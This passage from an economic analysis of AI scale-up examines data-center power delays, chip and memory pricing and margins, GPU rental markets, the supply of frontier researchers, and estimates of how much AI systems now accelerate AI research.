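| Site | Promised | What happened | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 | about 25 megawatts by then, 50 in early 2026 | late equipment, slow installation |
| Core Scientific, including Denton, Texas | 250 megawatts by the end of 2025 | several Denton buildings had no cooling equipment in late October 2025 | permits, a redesign, weather, construction |
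| Oracle, New Mexico | first delivery in the first half of 2027 | no approved pipeline route by mid-August 2026 | permits, pipeline, local opposition |

The first two sites don't support a strict version of either view. Their months-long delays came largely from ordinary construction problems. The first 50 megawatts in New Jersey still took only 10 to 11 months, which is unusually fast. Builders with more experience would probably have set later dates, and more money might have saved some weeks.

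Oracle's New Mexico campus is an example that supports the IEA's view. The developer planned to power it entirely with two on-site gas plants. Each would have stayed just below 250 tons of pollution a year, the level at which a much longer federal review applies. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, but its proposed legal cap was 248.9 tons. State officials doubted that they could enforce such a tight cap, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but can cost twice as much.

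The fuel cells still needed gas. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the pipeline still had no approved route on 15 August, the contractual opening date. Later that month the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the air permit proceedings, and in September it refused to let them resume. In June, SemiAnalysis had predicted that the site would get its first power in 2029. In September it expected first gas in April or May 2027 and full supply in mid-2028, if the remaining obstacles could be cleared. Such a large change in three months shows how hard legal delays are to predict.

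### The power needs of the largest training runs

In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 gigawatts. They began with training compute, which was growing four- to fivefold each year. The power required grows more slowly because chips become more efficient and developers train for longer. If compute grows 4.5-fold, efficiency improves by 40% and runs last 15% longer, power demand grows by

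4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

Epoch AI and EPRI used a range of 2.2 to 2.9, starting from runs of just over 100 megawatts. They extrapolated from past trends and didn't test whether suppliers could provide so much power.

The lower end looks achievable. Three campuses the size of the one in Shackelford County would have about 4 gigawatts of computing equipment, and developers can split a training run across campuses, as Google DeepMind has already done. A 16-gigawatt run would be much harder. It would use about as much power as the reliable capacity the American grid now gains in a year, and developers would also need electricity for experiments and customers. Epoch AI and EPRI thought more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity in the United States was plausible by 2030, so a run of that size would take up to a third of it.

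### Which delays money can shorten

Money most clearly shortens the wait for equipment. In one recorded sale, a buyer paid 16% more than the original price for someone else's place in a turbine maker's queue, or 46% more including all costs. Such a purchase can bring delivery within about two years instead of five. But buying a place in the queue doesn't increase the total amount of equipment, as is also true of ASML's queue.

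Holbrook and colleagues expect the United States to be short 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. Higher pay and overtime can attract workers from other projects, but training new electricians takes years. Builders can also pay factories to assemble electrical and mechanical systems in advance, which cuts on-site labor by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%.

Money does much less to speed up permits and lawsuits. In PJM's records from 2023 to early 2026, permitting accounts for 29% of changes to power projects' schedules and supply chains account for 23%. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects there that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of permit refusals, supply delays and failed financing. A rich developer can pay for cleaner equipment or move to Texas, where rules are easier, but cleaner equipment may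 not be enough, as the New Mexico campus shows.

Local opposition has so far had less effect than one might expect from the number of protests. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed freezes on new data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the freezes already in force, in four or more Indiana counties, affected no sites that were past an early stage. A freeze in Texas or northern Virginia would matter far more, and money could do little about it except move projects elsewhere.

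Public money might do more by insuring turbine manufacturers against a bust, as it could for chip factories. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed. Its successor, GE Vernova, plans to reach only 24 gigawatts a year and doesn't intend to enlarge its factories. Four companies make most of the West's turbine blades. Pandey and colleagues warn that shortages of specialized staff and metals might limit these companies' output even with insurance.

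The case for such insurance is weaker here than for chip factories, because engine makers are already expanding. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO expects to go from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Long-distance power lines are a better candidate for public money, because no single data center company has much reason to pay for a line that its competitors will also use. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect major private investment only in the 2030s. A government could order the transformers and pay for the engineering now, but it would still need permission for the route.

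## Prices and profits: who receives the extra money

Demand for chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, for reasons that had little to do with chip factories. The prices, profits and output of the following years therefore show how suppliers of scarce chips respond when buyers spend more. Until about 2025, most of the extra money bought more compute. In 2026 a larger share went to higher prices, and for memory, most of it did.

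### Margins along the supply chain

Nvidia was the first to make very large profits. The table shows its data center revenue and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products. The yearly figures come from Nvidia's annual reports, the quarterly figures from its November 2026 results, and the forecast from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

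| Period | Data center revenue | Gross margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $15 billion | 57% |
| Year to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | 73% |
| Year to January 2025 | $115 billion | 75% |
| August–October 2025 | about $51 billion | 73.4% |
| August–October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 74.8% |
| November 2026–January 2027 (forecast) | no separate forecast | 71–72% |

The 57% was unusually low because Nvidia wrote off unsold stock that year. Its margin was about 65% the year before. At 65%, Nvidia charges $2.86 for every dollar of production cost, and at 75% it charges $4. Its prices rose by about 40% relative to its costs, mostly in the first year of the boom. Some of that rise came from a shift from gaming chips to more profitable data center chips.

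TSMC's gross margin rose more slowly, from 54% in 2023 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a slight fall from the second quarter to early production of 2-nanometer chips. Higher prices explain only part of the rise since 2023, because some of TSMC's factories were underused that year.

TSMC may soon raise its packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though TSMC had not confirmed this. Packaging made up about 15% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a 20% increase would add about 3% to that cost. Nvidia sells a chip for roughly four times what it costs to make, so the increase would add less than 1% to the chip's price.

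The largest recent gains went to memory makers, which were losing money in 2023. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, to 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and 80% of it was operating profit, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). That profit, about $62 billion, was larger than TSMC's revenue for the quarter.

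Comparing two periods shows how much of each company's additional revenue became profit. The TSMC figures come from *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026), and the SK Hynix growth rates come from Ganglani.

| Company | Periods compared | Added revenue | Added profit | Profit as a share of added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2026 and a year earlier | $59 billion | $41.5 billion (operating) | 71% |
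| TSMC | July–September 2026 and a year earlier | NT$504 billion | NT$311 billion (after tax) | 62% |
| SK Hynix | July–September 2026 and the previous quarter | 25 trillion won | 23 trillion won (operating) | 90% |

Not all of this is economic rent. Most of a chipmaker's costs are fixed, so its profits rise quickly with output even at constant prices. But SK Hynix had little spare capacity in 2026, so most of its added profit must have come from higher prices and a shift toward more profitable products.

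Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of making AI chips also rose, from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The estimates are uncertain, and in the extreme case the share might not have risen at all. Any rise came partly from designers putting more memory on each chip, not only from higher memory prices.

Between 2024 and 2025, global spending on AI chips rose by about $76 billion, while the four largest American designers spent about $30 billion more on components. So roughly 40 cents of each additional dollar went to component makers, including 26 cents to makers of high-bandwidth memory. Most of the other 60 cents stayed with the chip designers, especially Nvidia. This split is approximate because the spending figure also covers Chinese chips, and neither figure includes networking, cooling or buildings.

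### How much of the growth was more compute

The simplest test compares growth in spending with growth in computing capacity. Hyperscaler capex has grown by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. If prices had followed that trend, the capacity sold each year should have grown by

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2 times

It actually grew by about 2.5 times a year. Taken at face value, this means that higher prices absorbed none of the extra money.

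That conclusion is too strong. Capex pays for much more than chips, and some of it pays for things that won't run until later years. Google's 2026 budget includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Epoch AI has measured a 49% yearly improvement since 2023, but it calculated that figure by dividing the compute sold by the money spent, so the figure already includes any price rise. Using it in place of the historical 30% gives 2.5, a perfect match, but the match would appear whether or not prices had risen.

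Epoch AI's data on chip purchases avoid the first problem, because they leave out buildings and turbines. Adding up the quarters gives these totals, in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Improvement in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 23% | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 91% | 3.1 times |

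Chip output clearly rose in response to spending. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-class chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, while their price fell slightly.

But Nvidia had set that price high from the start. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the older A100, but in 2023 it cost about 2.5 times as much, so buyers got only 27% more performance per dollar. Across all AI chips, average performance per dollar improved by just 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. The large gains came later, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced earlier models.

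The slow period allows a rough estimate of the price effect. Over those 15 months, performance per dollar rose by about 8%, whereas the historical trend would have raised it by 39%. Compute was therefore about 29% more expensive than on trend. Quarterly spending grew 7.1-fold, which splits into

7.1 = 1.29 (price) × 5.5 (quantity)

Growth in price and growth in quantity multiply, so their logarithms add and can be used to divide the total growth between them. Quantity accounts for about 87% of the growth (ln 5.5 ÷ ln 7.1).

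The figures for Nvidia, Microsoft and SK Hynix use the same method. For Nvidia, the price effect is the increase in what it charges per dollar of production cost, starting from a margin of either 65% or 57%. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in capex comes from higher component prices. The Microsoft figure uses that estimate and assumes that the company's capex grew by 70%, the same rate as for hyperscalers in general. The SK Hynix figure assumes that the company shipped 20% more memory than a year earlier.

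| Evidence | Growth in spending | Price effect | Share of growth that was quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips, early 2023 to mid-2024 | 7.1 times | 29% | 87% |
| Nvidia's data centers business, two years to January 2025 | 7.7 times | 40–72% | 73–84% |
| Microsoft's capex in 2026 | 1.7 times (assumed) | 15% | about 73% |
| SK Hynix's sales, year to the third quarter of 2026 | more than 4 times | more than 230% | 13% at most |

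By the spending formula given earlier, the first two estimates imply a supply elasticity of roughly 3 to 7, and the last implies about 0.15. The difference is mostly due to slack in supply. In 2023 memory makers had unsold stock, and AI used only a small part of TSMC's advanced wafers, so suppliers could shift output to AI quickly. By 2026 they had used up most of that slack. An extra public dollar spent in December 2026 would probably buy less than the average dollar Microsoft spends, because Microsoft buys partly under contracts it signed before prices rose.

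These estimates also depend on how fast chips would have improved without the boom, which nobody knows. If the trend had been 50% a year instead of 30%, quantity would account for about 78% of the growth in the first row, not 87%. Another weakness is that official prices don't reflect rationing. If a buyer must wait a year for a $30,000 chip, it isn't really available at that price.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of quantity. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Better memory and faster links between chips account for much of the difference. Peak speed therefore understates how much useful work buyers got for their money. This extra work may justify some of the higher spending on memory.

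### Why old chips became more expensive to rent

Rental prices show the shortage more clearly than purchase prices, because many rental contracts are short and their prices can change quickly. Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server, the building and electricity. In 2024 the market rental price was about $2 an hour. By early 2026 some AI laboratories had signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for chips that were about two years old.

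The price of an old chip would normally fall as more efficient chips became available, because buyers wouldn't pay more for it than the same work would cost on a new one. Patel estimates that, by this logic, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour once Blackwell chips were plentiful, and about $0.70 once Rubin chips were.

But this works only if buyers can get as many new chips as they want. When they can't, they compete for old ones, and the price depends on how much revenue a chip can generate. That amount has risen because AI models have improved. Patel's example is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is more capable than GPT-4 and cheaper to run. An H100 can therefore produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and customers will pay more for that text.

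Renting an H100 at $2.40 an hour costs about $21,000 a year, not much less than the $26,000 it cost to buy one in 2025. A government that rented 100,000 of them at that price would pay the owners about $880 million a year above cost. That money would not add any H100s, because the government would be renting existing chips that would otherwise have gone to private users willing to pay slightly less.

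High rents have some value because they encourage owners to keep old chips running instead of scrapping them, and to move chips to more profitable uses. A state might accept the cost if it thinks AGI research is worth more than what private users do with the same chips.

### What early buyers gain

When scarcity pushes up the price of compute, the gain goes to the customer if the contract is long and to the chips' owner if it is short. Most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, so it keeps paying the old price while the market price climbs. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has rented out more than 98% of its compute on contracts of more than three years and can't raise the price until they end.

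Early buyers also took a risk. If Rubin chips had become plentiful and the rent of an H100 had fallen to $0.70, a customer with a five-year contract at $2 would have kept paying nearly three times the market price. Part of the early buyers' gain is therefore a reward for taking that risk, which Anthropic, for one, chose to limit.

SK Hynix's long-term memory contracts, which typically last five years, now let prices follow the market only within a range agreed with each customer. This gives customers some protection against another jump in prices and SK Hynix some protection against a crash. A buyer without such a contract has no protection from a price rise.

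Nvidia has used its profits to secure parts and capacity ahead of later buyers. Its commitments to buy this supply rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. A new buyer may be able to get scarce parts only by buying finished chips from Nvidia and paying its margin.

Companies with their own chip designs avoid that margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Some of the difference arises because the estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would pay more. Designing a competitive chip takes years, so this doesn't help a government that wants fast results.

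ASML could take much more of the gain than it does, because doubling the price of its EUV tools would barely change the cost of a data center. But Patel says ASML has never raised its prices by more than its tools' capabilities improved. Early EUV tools cost about $150 million, and he expects the price to reach about $400 million by 2028, but the newer tools are more than twice as capable.

ASML probably avoids exploiting shortages because it depends on the same few customers for decades. Three of them, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, helped pay for the development of EUV in 2012. If ASML exploited a shortage, these customers could design chips that need fewer EUV steps, delay orders or fund alternatives. TSMC seems to reason similarly, since it charges much less than its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says he would like to.

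AI chips stay expensive even when ASML and TSMC hold back on price, because companies further down the chain, such as memory makers, Nvidia and owners of rental chips, charge as much as buyers will pay and collect the extra profit. A government that started buying late would mostly deal with those companies. Most capacity is already under contract, so the government would have to bid for what is left, and it would pay the highest price in the market unless it used legal powers to move ahead of other buyers.

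### Do high profits pay for new capacity?

Defenders of high prices reply that the extra profits give suppliers both the money and a reason to build factories, so spending that buys few chips today may lead to many more in three years. If they are right, public spending could speed up AI even when most of it first goes into higher prices.

The history of the memory industry partly supports this argument, since memory makers resumed building only after prices recovered from the 2023 slump. TSMC's investment has also followed its profits. It spent roughly $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024 and about $40 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026. For 2027, analysts expect about $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion, according to a report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

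But suppliers' profits have grown far beyond what they invest.

| Company | Profit | Investment | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | about $24 billion after tax, July–September 2026 | $13.8 billion in the same quarter | over $126 billion in cash and securities |
| SK Hynix | 83 trillion won before tax and interest, July–September 2026 | at least 40 trillion won in all of 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025 | 100 trillion won planned for shareholders |
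| Nvidia | $65 billion after tax, August–October 2026 | supply commitments up by $111 billion in the quarter | $28 billion paid to shareholders in the quarter |

TSMC's quarterly investment figure comes from 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC made both decisions in October. Little that it ordered then could arrive before the end of the year, so the unchanged capex budget doesn't mean TSMC ignored the stronger demand. The 2027 budget will be a better test of whether it is investing more in response.

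SK Hynix is the clearest case against the reply. Its operating profit in one quarter would cover its 2026 investment twice, yet its investment rose by only about a third while its quarterly revenue more than quadrupled. It has few places to put new machines until 2027, when the first part of its new site at Yongin goes into full operation and it plans to invest considerably more. If a government raised its profits further, the company would get money it can't use yet and hardly any new reason to build, since memory is already extremely profitable.

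Higher profits matter most when they make the difference between a factory being worth building and not. Raising a memory maker from a loss to a healthy profit can restart construction. Raising its operating margin from 75% to 80% probably changes very little, because the company fears low memory prices in 2029, after several new factories have opened, and today's high price is a poor guide to prices then. A five-year contract with a minimum price protects the company against that risk directly, and for much less money.

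Nvidia's profits are more closely linked to capacity. Its $390 billion in commitments gives suppliers a reason to expand, and a smaller or less profitable company could not have made them credibly. Its operating expenses, which include research on future chips, also rose by 57% in a year, to $9.2 billion a quarter. Nvidia still paid its shareholders three times that amount. The public dollar that became Nvidia's profit in December 2026 would probably also go to shareholders, or pay for commitments that Nvidia could already afford.

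High margins also attract competitors. The shortage and the prospect of high prices have already led Elon Musk to plan a chip factory, Terafab, without public money. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others and was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC ran the factory. Fear of losing customers may push TSMC to build more than it would for profit alone, but a new factory would still take years to add to the supply of chips.

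## Labour-market evidence: can funding create more frontier researchers

Part of the extra money spent competing for researchers goes to higher pay, just as part of the extra money spent competing for chips becomes profit for suppliers when factories can't quickly make more. Competition for researchers moved some well-known ones between companies in 2025 and 2026 but produced few new ones, because people learn to manage very large training runs mainly by working on them. Public money can add some researchers through immigration and retraining. AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research, and they need chips to run on.

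### How many frontier researchers there are

A frontier-capable researcher is someone who can design, run or repair the largest training runs, or choose the experiments that shape them, without close supervision. Many thousands of people publish AI research, but most have never worked on a run of that size.

Public staff counts cover all employees, so they give only an upper limit on the number of researchers. Epoch AI's database *AI companies* takes its counts of full-time permanent employees from company statements and press reports. Its Google count covers only the main AI division, so it leaves out many support workers of the kind included in OpenAI's total. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used Epoch AI's counts to estimate how fast the two leading independent developers are growing.

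| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in staff | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Staff in 2027 if that growth continues | 7,400 | 14,000 |
| Staff one year earlier, by division | about 4,400 | about 4,700 |

Market research firms often give higher numbers, but they don't publish their methods.

Researchers are a minority of these employees. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 people in research and engineering, roughly a third of its staff. At that share, each company would have had about 1,500 such people in 2026. The share may well have fallen since, because Epoch AI found that sales was the largest hiring category in both companies' job postings. Many of the engineers work on products and never on large training runs. Each company plausibly has a few hundred frontier-capable researchers, but this is a guess.

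### Why people learn the work on the job

Small experiments don't reliably predict the results of large ones. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said some new methods work at large scale but not at small scale, and named compute for large experiments as a bottleneck. Anthropic has a team for this problem. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", which includes reducing uncertainty before the company commits compute to a run. Someone who has only trained small models has had little chance to learn which results carry over to large ones.

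That experience is expensive to provide. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had roughly 4,700 employees and was spending on compute at a rate of about $8.5 million per employee per year. Much of that compute serves customers, but universities can't offer anything comparable. Smaller companies have the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments.

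A government could pay for some of this practice. At the high rents of early 2026, 1,000 H100s cost about $21 million a year. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, around 60% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Fifty teams with 1,000 chips each would cost about $1 billion a year and use about 0.25% of the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Their members would learn on training runs as large as those for a model from 2022, well behind the frontier but far beyond most academic work. Other users would have to give up those chips, so the programme would slow some private work while it trained people.

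### What very high pay did in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 Meta set up a new AI laboratory and tried to hire its competitors' researchers for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. That August, OpenAI gave bonuses to people who had stayed. It paid more for the same research to the extent that they would have stayed anyway.

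Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* lists 27 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026. In 2025 the most notable flow was from OpenAI to Meta, and in 2026 it was from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these moves changed the total number of frontier researchers. Keenable doesn't claim the list is complete, and it leaves out people who joined from universities or other industries, so it can't show how many newcomers the high pay attracted.

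Researchers who change employers can reduce the amount of research done for a while. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months hold back hiring at new AI laboratories. If each of the 27 researchers had waited nine months, the field would have lost about 20 years of work. The real loss is probably much smaller, because California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements.

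FutureSearch's example of Reflection AI, a young American developer, suggests that experienced people are hard to hire even with plenty of capital. The company has grown to about 320 employees, but few are identifiable senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Changing employers can still speed up progress if it gives a good researcher more compute or a better team. A government project could gain from this if it had chips that private laboratories lacked. But much of its gain would be a loss to the company the researcher left, which might have been closer to AGI.

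The number of frontier researchers grows when developers hire newcomers and have them work beside experienced people. OpenAI and Anthropic are both doing this quickly. The pace depends partly on how many newcomers one experienced researcher can supervise, and a bidding war for researchers doesn't raise that number.

### When research money becomes higher pay

Economists saw the same problem in older government research programmes. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared federal research spending with scientists' and engineers' pay in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get this raise, according to *Rerouting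 the Pork Barrel*, a column about the study. This makes a general boom in technical jobs a less likely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research government R&D funding produces may be 30–50% too high. An overestimate of that size would mean that 23–33% of the measured increase in research spending is higher pay. Companies that receive no public money also have to match the higher salaries, so those with fixed research budgets employ fewer people.

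Two features of AI change this result in opposite directions. Frontier researchers are a much smaller and more specialised group than physicists, so extra demand should raise their pay more. But their pay is a small part of the cost of research. Suppose a developer has 1,500 researchers earning $2 million each, or $3 billion in all, and spends $40 billion on compute. A 30% pay rise would add $0.9 billion, about 2% of the total. The developer could absorb that without cutting its research much, and losing the people who know how to run its next model would hurt it far more.

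Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists and engineers without checking whether universities would train more of them. He proposed, among other things, grants for universities that produced more science graduates and fellowships that students could take to a university of their choice. His general point applies well to AI, since private demand for frontier researchers hardly needs a subsidy in 2026. But universities can't provide the last stage of these researchers' training, so a policy based on his argument would also pay for trainees' compute, or for training places that companies would not otherwise have offered.

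The doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget is a test of what happens when research funding grows quickly and then stops growing. The budget of the NIH, which funds most American public medical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then failed to keep up with inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), found that the sudden slowdown caused serious problems, above all for young researchers. Universities had expanded and trained more people, who then competed for grants that were no longer growing. The share of applications funded fell from about 30% to about 20%.

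The NIH doubling did increase the number of researchers, but it also shows the harm a short burst of funding can do. An AGI programme that trained people for five years and then lost its funding could leave them without the compute they need to use their skills. That would matter less during a private boom, when companies would hire them, than after a crash. The NIH case is weak evidence about pay at the frontier, because most of the money went to university laboratories with modest salaries and long queues of applicants.

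### Faster and slower ways to add people

| Route | Time before the person starts | Effect on the number of frontier researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hire from another developer | weeks, or up to a year with a non-compete | none |
| Admit an experienced foreign researcher | weeks to months | raises the US total |
| Retrain a physicist or mathematician | about 1–2 years to become useful | raises the world total |
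| Fund a new doctoral student | 5–6 years or more | raises the world total |

Immigration is the fastest way for the United States to gain experienced people. The O-1A visa, for scientists and others of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit. For an extra fee, the immigration service responds within 15 business days. The visa suits a researcher with a strong record of publications or prizes better than an engineer whose best work is all secret.

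The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, takes longer. Congress limits new H-1B visas for most employers to 85,000 a year, including 20,000 reserved for people with advanced American degrees. Employers register candidates in March, and candidates who win the lottery can start work in October. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from the limit.

The Trump administration made this route more expensive, then changed it to favour well-paid workers. In September 2025 a presidential proclamation imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for 12 months. In February 2026 a new rule replaced the equal lottery with one that gives candidates at the highest of four wage levels four entries and those at the lowest one. Frontier developers pay enough to benefit from the new lottery, and $100,000 is small compared with what they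 spend on compute per employee. The payment is a much heavier burden for universities and small companies, which might have trained the next group of researchers.

Visas also increase America's share of AGI research more than they speed up AGI's arrival. A researcher's move from a London laboratory to one in San Francisco speeds up worldwide progress only if the researcher has more compute or better colleagues there. A secret government project might be unable to use many of these recruits, since foreign citizens generally can't get American security clearances.

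Retraining is slower but adds people who weren't working on AI before, and it has a good record. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist before he helped write an influential 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. OpenAI has run a six-month paid residency for researchers from other fields. People who finish such a course still need more experience, so a reasonable estimate is that most will take one to two years to contribute much.

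American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates a year in physics and another 2,000 in mathematics and statistics. If a tenth of one year's graduates retrained in AI, about 400 people would enter the field, a large number compared with the few hundred researchers at a leading company who can do frontier work. But AI developers already offer physicists much higher pay than universities do, so an extra stipend would change few decisions. Public money would mainly help those who want to switch but can't find supervision or compute.

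A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 would probably finish in 2032 or 2033. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If this is right, new doctoral places would come far too late to ease the shortage of researchers. They would be worth more if progress stalled and the field needed new ideas, and a government deciding what to fund can't rule that out.

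### Do people or compute limit research?

More researchers help only if they have enough compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution in the CES function. σ is above 1 when two inputs are good substitutes and near 0 when each is of little use without the other.

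If a developer chooses the cheapest mix of the two, the function implies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. So σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper during these years, and developers used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute a very good substitute for researchers.

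Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI models, so each useful experiment takes more compute as those models grow. They therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

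A made-up developer shows how the same history can give both answers.

| | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 1,000 |
| Units of research compute | 100 | 100,000 |
| Compute for one near-frontier experiment | 10 units | 10,000 units |
| Compute per employee | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Near-frontier experiments per employee | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its old level, and compute per employee rises 100-fold. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is then ln 100 ÷ ln 10 = 2. Suppose also that each near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much. The number of these experiments per employee then falls tenfold, and σ between experiments and labour is ln 10 ÷ ln 100 = 0.5.

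Neither estimate is strong enough to set a budget on its own. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff counts include people in sales and operations, which is harmless only if their share of staff stayed constant. Recent growth in sales hiring makes that doubtful for any later update of the estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had just one figure for research compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

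This assumption especially weakens the second estimate. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments and puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly. The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements.

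Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses a model between the two, as described by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the case where σ is 1. Doubling labor makes progress 46% faster, doubling compute makes it 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. To double progress with labor alone, a developer would need 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times as much. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guessed the same figure. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that each worker would need to be about 5 times as fast, while Anthropic's statements implied about 40. People close to the work therefore disagree by a factor of ten on how soon a shortage of compute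 cancels the benefit of more labor.

### What changes when AI does the research

The labor in that formula can come from AI systems as well as people. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

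METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside check. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

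Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible developer will also double the compute for testing the researchers' ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, labor then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Of METR's 80%, 44 points would come from AI and 36 from the extra compute.

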